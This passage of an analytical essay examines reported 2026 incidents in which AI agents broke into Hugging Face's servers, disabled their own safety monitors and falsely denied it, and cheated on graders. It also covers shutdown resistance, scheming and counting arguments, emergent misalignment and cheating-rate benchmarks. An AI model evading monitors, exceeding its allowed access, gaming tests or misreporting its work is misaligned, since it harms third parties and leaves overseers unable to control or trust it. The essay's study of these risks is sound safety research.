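The Associated Press guidance that she cites asks journalists to explain what a system does, who built it and who could be affected. Journalists can describe the Hugging Face intrusion in those terms. The agency also uses the disputed phrase itself. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it takes action beyond the task it was asked to perform, and the agents in the intrusion meet that definition.

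Navaroli also worries that human-like language can draw attention away from the responsibility of the company that built the system. The artist Eryk Salvaggio, whom she recommends, develops this point in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He argues that OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks that no model had ever solved, gave the agents no way to quit and left open a route to the internet. He would call the agents "off leash" rather than rogue. OpenAI's account supports most of these points. They are a good reason to blame OpenAI, but not to doubt what the agents did, because the blame depends on the agents being able to do harm.

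Salvaggio also argues from mechanism. In his view, agents still work by next-token prediction, and training has made them favour the kinds of text that led to correct answers before. He concludes that anyone who trains a model to find weaknesses in software should expect it to find them. His argument therefore predicts the incident, and he thinks such a result is worth worrying about.

He also points out that the 1,200 agents that exchanged notes were mostly runs of one model rather than independent systems. Their mistakes are therefore likely to coincide, and a flaw that would do little harm in one run can do a lot when hundreds of runs share it.

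But the claim that people had removed the safeguards does not apply to every case. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing routine coding work, not a hacking test. The faulty set-up of Anthropic's tests explains how Claude got online, but it does not fully explain what Claude did there. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

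In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate, not the numbers or probabilities. He complains that journalists treat people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers, and that the industry has been able to set the terms of the debate. This is a reason to discount insiders' predictions, especially if they profit from making their products sound powerful. It is a weaker reason to doubt the incidents, because outsiders found some of the evidence. Hugging Face reported its own break-in, independent researchers found the wiki edits, and the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models take unauthorised actions online in its own tests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

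A broader objection is that AI cannot act independently at all. If this means that a person must direct each harmful step, the July incident is a counterexample, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The objection is true if it means that people chose the model's training, tools and tasks, but an agent that lacks independence in this sense can still break into a company's servers.

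### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI names four patterns behind the July incident: cheating to get a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evidence for persistence is good. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. A task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved.

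OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the test's infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, similarly thinks that when the scoring program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. It is plausible that these rewards led to the break-in, but a rise in probing during training doesn't by itself show that they did. An experiment after the incident is more informative about the conditions involved, because it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

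Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but believed (in an undemanding sense) that the grader would also check how they had found it. They continued the attack to satisfy that check, which did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so continuing gained them nothing. This complicates the idea that agents simply pursue reward, because they were acting on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

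OpenAI was less sure about the two cases in October. It suggested that they could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to complete its task and reads routine instructions as permission to remove whatever seems to be in the way. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

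Over-persistence fits the known results of the shutdown experiments, where models mostly resisted in order to finish a task. It explains the false denial less well, because denying the change did nothing to complete the work. The denial might have been an honest error in the agent's summary, like Claude's wrong account of how it added two numbers. A single case cannot settle whether over-persistence was the cause, but researchers could test this by giving agents many similar jobs and varying whether the monitor gets in the way. An agent that is only over-persistent should leave the monitor alone when removing it would not help with the task. It should also remove an obstructive component unrelated to safety as readily as it would remove an obstructive monitor.

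OpenAI had offered a more specific explanation for earlier trouble with long-running agents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's decision to pause its internal use of the model, but thought that better memory would only make incidents rarer. In his view, a model that gets round restrictions to finish a task, when this is obviously not what the user wants, shows the most classic alignment failure. The long-term remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better memory would help an agent that forgets a rule but do little for one that remembers the rule and works around it.

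### A threshold for acting

Choosing a remedy may require knowing the cause, but deciding whether to stop something often does not. A simple rule from decision theory is to act when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability of harm if nobody acts, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and c is the loss that acting would cause. The cause of the behaviour affects the decision only through p, L and c.

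Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company lets its agents use the live internet during tests. If past incidents were due to over-persistence, the chance of serious damage in the next month is 1%. If the agents tend to evade oversight, the chance is 6%. The company considers the first explanation 80% likely, so

p = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

The damage would cost $50 million, and cutting off internet access would prevent it. The table shows whether cutting off access would be worthwhile if a month without it cost the company $400,000 in delays, and if it cost $2 million.

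| What the company believes | p | p × L | Cut access at $400,000? | Cut access at $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly over-persistence | 1% | $0.5 million | Yes | No |
| Certainly evasion | 6% | $3 million | Yes | Yes |
| 80% over-persistence, 20% evasion | 2% | $1 million | Yes | No |

At the lower cost, the company should cut off access whichever explanation is right, so it need not wait for the investigation. Even a critic who is certain that language models cannot try to evade anything, and would put p at 1%, should agree. At the higher cost, the company should leave access on for now but cut it off if it learns that the agents were evading oversight. An investigation would have a 20% chance of showing this and saving the company $1 million, so an immediate and reliable answer would be worth up to $200,000.

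The result also depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only $10 million of the damage and the organisations its agents break into would bear the rest, the company's expected loss is $200,000. The company would then leave access on even at the lower cost, although cutting access off would be better for everyone taken together.

OpenAI has adopted a procedure of this kind for its most severe alerts. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and they do not have to find out why the agent acted as it did. Even if 19 in 20 such alerts were false, pausing for all of them would be worthwhile if the loss avoided when an alert was true were more than 20 times the loss caused by each pause.

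### Suspending a medicine, restricting an agent

Drug regulators routinely act before anyone has explained how a medicine harms patients. They can suspend it if its risks seem to outweigh its benefits. Thalidomide's German manufacturer was right to withdraw it in November 1961, soon after doctors linked it to severe limb defects in babies, even though biologists did not identify the main protein through which it causes them until 2010.

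A suspension can also do harm. In March 2021 many European countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. The European Medicines Agency concluded within days that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and most of the countries resumed, but the pause had delayed vaccinations during an epidemic. Tests of AI agents have benefits too. Developers use them to find out what a model might do after release, and a test without internet access may miss some of that behaviour.

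The developers' measures were mostly provisional. Anthropic installed a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI cut off live internet access during training and evaluation. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, "at significant cost". In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company sought more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests. Holding back that run is more like refusing to approve a new drug without better trials than like suspending an old one. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that the companies did not give up developing new models. The threshold rule would require them to do so only if narrower measures left a risk large enough to justify the much greater loss.

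OpenAI acted less promptly before the July incident. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw some unauthorised internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the service and testing resumed, but those leading the response did not know about the message board. By 8 July agents had re-established the board. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

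A larger difference is who makes the decision. A regulator can overrule a drug company, and in the United States the company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction. An analyst told Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, that OpenAI's system for disclosing incidents is "internal and voluntary". The wiki case shows what this allows. A company that bears only part of the loss may also set its threshold too high, as in the example above.

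Outside scrutiny has increased somewhat. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the July incident, and Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools so that investigators can request them. With such records, developers can act before they know the cause of an incident and still find it later.

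### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

An obvious objection to the threshold rule is that it can justify almost anything. Suppose somebody claims that a piece of software has a one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is eight lives. If a government values a life at $10 million, then under the rule it should spend up to $80 million to remove this risk. The same reasoning would apply to any other threat that somebody invents.

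The rule needs a probability with some support. Nobody can distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion by intuition, yet the difference changes the result a thousandfold. Acting can also carry a small chance of terrible consequences. A pause, for example, might delay a medical discovery or let a more reckless developer take the lead. If unsupported guesses count in favour of acting, they must also count against it, and there is then no reason to expect the total to favour acting.

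This reply does not fully solve the problem, because a well-supported probability can be very small while the loss is enormous. Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. The decisions OpenAI and Anthropic faced in 2026 were different, because their agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and the losses at stake were ordinary in size.

A small probability per run can become a large one over many runs. Anthropic recorded three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, another 141,006 runs under the same conditions would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one incident. However, the incidents were clustered in one partner's faulty tests, so repairing those tests should lower the rate considerably.

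The objection is more relevant to claims about human extinction, for which the incidents are much weaker evidence. But the people who make these claims do not usually rely on tiny probabilities. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Veiga notes that experts have reached no consensus on how likely any such catastrophe is. Someone who rejects Hubinger's figure has to argue that it is far too high, which disputes the evidence for p, not the rule.

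## Arguments from mechanism that predict danger

Some people who fear AI also argue from how developers build and train it, and they discount reassuring behaviour much as their opponents discount alarming behaviour. A model that passes every safety test does not reassure them, because they think a dangerous model would pass too. The incidents of 2026 gave them some support, but their main arguments are older and do not depend on any incident.

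### Why almost any goal might favour power

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an argument that an AI system could become dangerous without hating people or fearing death. Its usual name is instrumental convergence, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A system with a goal tends to choose actions that bring the goal closer.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, it helps to stay switched on and to have more money, computing power and influence.
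3. Systems with a wide range of goals are therefore likely to avoid shutdown and gather power, even if nobody gave them a wish to survive.
4. If such a system is more capable than the people trying to stop it, it will probably succeed.

A system whose only goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them if it stays on and acquires more computers. The July break-in, in which agents attacked another company while looking for answers to a test, resembles this on a small scale.

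Thorstad finds two gaps in the argument. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on might serve one goal and conflict with another, so we can't infer that the system will resist shutdown unless we know how it weighs its goals. The argument also has to hold when the system's actions are leading to a catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals a system might have.

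Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, has proved a more formal version. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that expects to do better switched on than off will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop, especially since a request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. o3 and GPT-5 fit this description fairly well, and Grok 4 fits it less well. Thorstad adds that his dog sometimes disobeys but "will not eat me". He has good evidence about dogs, but the dispute is over whether we have similar evidence about future AI.

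Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have made it behave perfectly in training. Suppose it then enters a new situation where it can shut itself down or move to one of nine other states that it can keep returning to. Take any set of rewards under which it would choose shutdown, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those nine states. The new set fits the training equally well, but under it an agent that cares enough about the future would avoid shutdown. Each set that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so the chance that the agent shuts itself down is at most about one in ten.

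The proof is sound, but Thorstad rejects its assumption that all the options are equally likely. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. Having several bad options does not make an honest person less likely to walk away, even if they have never faced this exact situation. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so one that declines to steal a garden snake will probably decline to steal an albino one. Thorstad accepts the more modest worry that models get too little practice with shutdown requests in training.

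### Counting the goals that training might produce

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a kind of counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if the space we are drawing from contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

The best-known example is in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A model that wanted to maximise the number of paperclips, say, might behave well so that its developers would leave its goal alone and release it. The argument has four steps:

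1. Good performance in training may be a good way to gain power later.
2. If it is, a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well, whereas a model that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal.
3. Training rewards performance, so it can't directly tell a schemer from a model that means well.
4. There are many more possible schemers than non-schemers that would do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

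Carlsmith calls step 4 the strict counting argument and does not accept it as it stands. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican. Training may similarly favour one class of model over another. Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome large numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million.

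Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version of the argument, which holds that many routes lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than people and is trained with standard methods. He calls this reasoning unprincipled and informal, and suspects that he may find it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. He also gives reasons to expect less scheming. The effort a schemer puts into working out when to behave may reduce its performance, and training may alter its goals even if it behaves perfectly.

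In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to counting altogether. They point out that a parallel argument would show that neural networks cannot learn. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 new photographs as cats or dogs, and only one is entirely correct. A large network could fit its training photographs perfectly and still label the new ones in any of these ways. If all of these ways were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than chance. But such networks usually do well on new photographs, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

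This refutes the strict argument, but Carlsmith had already abandoned it. Some critics think it also damages the hazy version, since "there are many ways to fail, so take failure seriously" would have been a poor guide in the case of the photographs. Defenders reply that networks did often fail on new data until researchers found ways to prevent it, and that nobody has yet found ways to prevent scheming. This reply is reasonable, but it turns the counting argument into a claim about which methods researchers have found so far, and counting goals doesn't support that claim.

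Training can leave a goal undetermined. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned the obvious alternative, which an observer could have guessed by looking at the levels, rather than one of the countless other goals that would have fitted its training. Predicting which goal a model will learn therefore requires knowing which alternatives training makes easy, and a count of the possible goals does not provide this.

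### What would count against them

Someone who expects AI to scheme can explain away any good behaviour, just as a critic who thinks that language models cannot deceive can explain away any deceptive transcript. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, arguing that they present no theory that data could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI trained by anything like present methods will have alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

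The power-seeking argument can be tested. If it is right, agents on long tasks should often acquire access or resources that would help them, unless something in their training or instructions discourages it. If capable agents with many different goals consistently passed up such opportunities without special training to do so, that would count against the argument. Supporters can answer that today's agents are not capable enough, but they should then say what level would be. The shutdown experiments are mixed evidence, since some models resisted shutdown while they had a task to finish and others never resisted.

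Carlsmith's argument is harder to test, because a competent schemer would try to pass safety tests. Suppose we start from his 25% probability that a model is a schemer. If schemers and other models are equally likely to pass an ordinary safety test, a pass has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the probability at 25%. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers set traps that look like real chances to escape, and that a schemer would take each chance 30% of the time while other models never would. A model that passes ten independent traps then has less than a 1% chance of being a schemer. But if there is a 50% chance that a schemer would recognise every trap of this design, ten passes only lower the probability to about 15%.

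If failing a test would raise the probability that a model is scheming, passing it must lower that probability, even if only slightly. Carlsmith proposes work that could provide stronger evidence, including setting traps, measuring a model's internal activity and experimenting on models that researchers deliberately train to scheme.

### Predicting people and imitating them

Yudkowsky also argues that training on human writing does not limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers can easily write down the product, followed by the two primes. A model that has to predict the primes after seeing the product must factor it, which is far harder. Predicting a person's mistakes is also harder than making them. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model must predict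 findings that the scientists themselves may have been unable to predict.

Yudkowsky is right that predicting the next word can require more than human ability. But we can infer little about how well training will teach a task from how hard the task is to do perfectly. One commenter gave the example of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, yet a program can win a third of its games without having learned anything. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that a next-word predictor cannot exceed human intelligence, but it does not show that any particular model will.

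Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, start from similar training but conclude that an advanced imitation learner very probably won't take control of humanity and let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, whereas an advanced imitation learner imitates humans well.

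The two arguments are compatible. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your mistakes. She may be much cleverer than you, but while she plays you, she does what you would do. The disagreement is over whether part of a powerful predictor might start to pursue goals of its own. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, that the part making these choices would have accurate prediction as its goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with control of the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that this is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas a prediction is over almost at once. They add that this part would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation, so it would have no reason to think they could.

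Cohen and Hutter reply similarly to the idea of a schemer hidden inside an imitator. During training, the schemer would help only by letting the part that imitates humans give the answer. A rock could do that, they write, so training should tend to replace the schemer with something simpler. This is the kind of selection pressure that Carlsmith hoped for. But Cohen and Hutter admit that their reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

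Their conclusion holds only if the training rewards the system for matching records of human behaviour, and the system does this well enough that people would struggle to tell its behaviour from a human's. It also covers only human extinction. People lie, steal and blackmail, so a perfect imitation of them might do so too. No human has ever run thousands of copies of himself at once, so the history of individuals is an imperfect guide to what many imitators could do together.

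Models trained by reinforcement learning do not meet these conditions. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude them because developers train them to be as competent as possible, rather than as human-like as possible. They think that sufficiently competent agents that plan over the long term could well cause extinction, and that governments should restrict them. A language model trained only on next-token prediction comes close to meeting the conditions. But ChatGPT, Claude and the agents built on them have also been trained by reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter do not say how much of it is too much. Anyone who cites their argument to show that current agents are safe overlooks this post-training, as do critics who call the same agents "just" next-word predictors.

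### A result that surprised researchers

If knowledge of the training process were a good guide to behaviour, experts should be able to predict what a small change in training will do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested such a change by training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. When they then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of preregistered questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

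In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and the context in which the assistant supplied it. In another version, the code was insecure only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers mainly when that phrase was present, so a safety test without it would have missed most of the problem.

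Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible results, which included the real ones. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Such ratings are less precise than numerical forecasts, but they are better evidence than people's memories of what they expected.

Few people had predicted this result, though it is easy to explain afterwards from the same facts. People who secretly sabotage a customer's code probably have other bad intentions, so the simplest way for a model to fit the examples may be to write as such a person would. Betley and colleagues used ordinary training on examples, not reinforcement learning, so the result also shows that an imitator's safety depends on whom or what it imitates.

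Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Developers built all these models in broadly the same way. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

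| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A more serious concern is that some models may have recognised the scenarios as tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models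 from learning the answers in training, but they could still notice that a situation looks artificial.

UK AISI found a narrower range in July, when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute regards its figures as lower bounds, because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table. AISI tested older models on different tasks, so the two results don't conflict, but either ranking of the companies might not hold for other models or tasks. The institute thought that cheating depends largely on the particular training techniques, not just on how capable a model is.

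The rate can also change greatly without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, although such agents rarely cheated when alone. Labelling the cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone is therefore a poor guide to how often they will cheat in a group.

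These differences weaken any confident prediction that relies only on what the models have in common. The arguments "It was trained to predict text, so it will not scheme to beat the test" and "Training rewards success, so it will cheat whenever it can" each apply equally to Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who knew only the general method of training should have predicted a very wide range for the next model. Knowing the developer would not have narrowed it much, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Knowing whether the scoring programs used in training detected cheating or rewarded it would probably help more, but developers publish little about this.

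Someone who expects models to scheme can accept all the cheating rates in the table, because cheating is not the same as seeking power. A scheming model might even cheat less than others to avoid attention. But anyone who takes that view cannot also treat a high cheating rate as a sign of scheming without saying which rates would be evidence against it. Even the low rates offer limited reassurance, since at 0.8%, a company that ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a thousand tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's should expect it to cheat on about eight of them.
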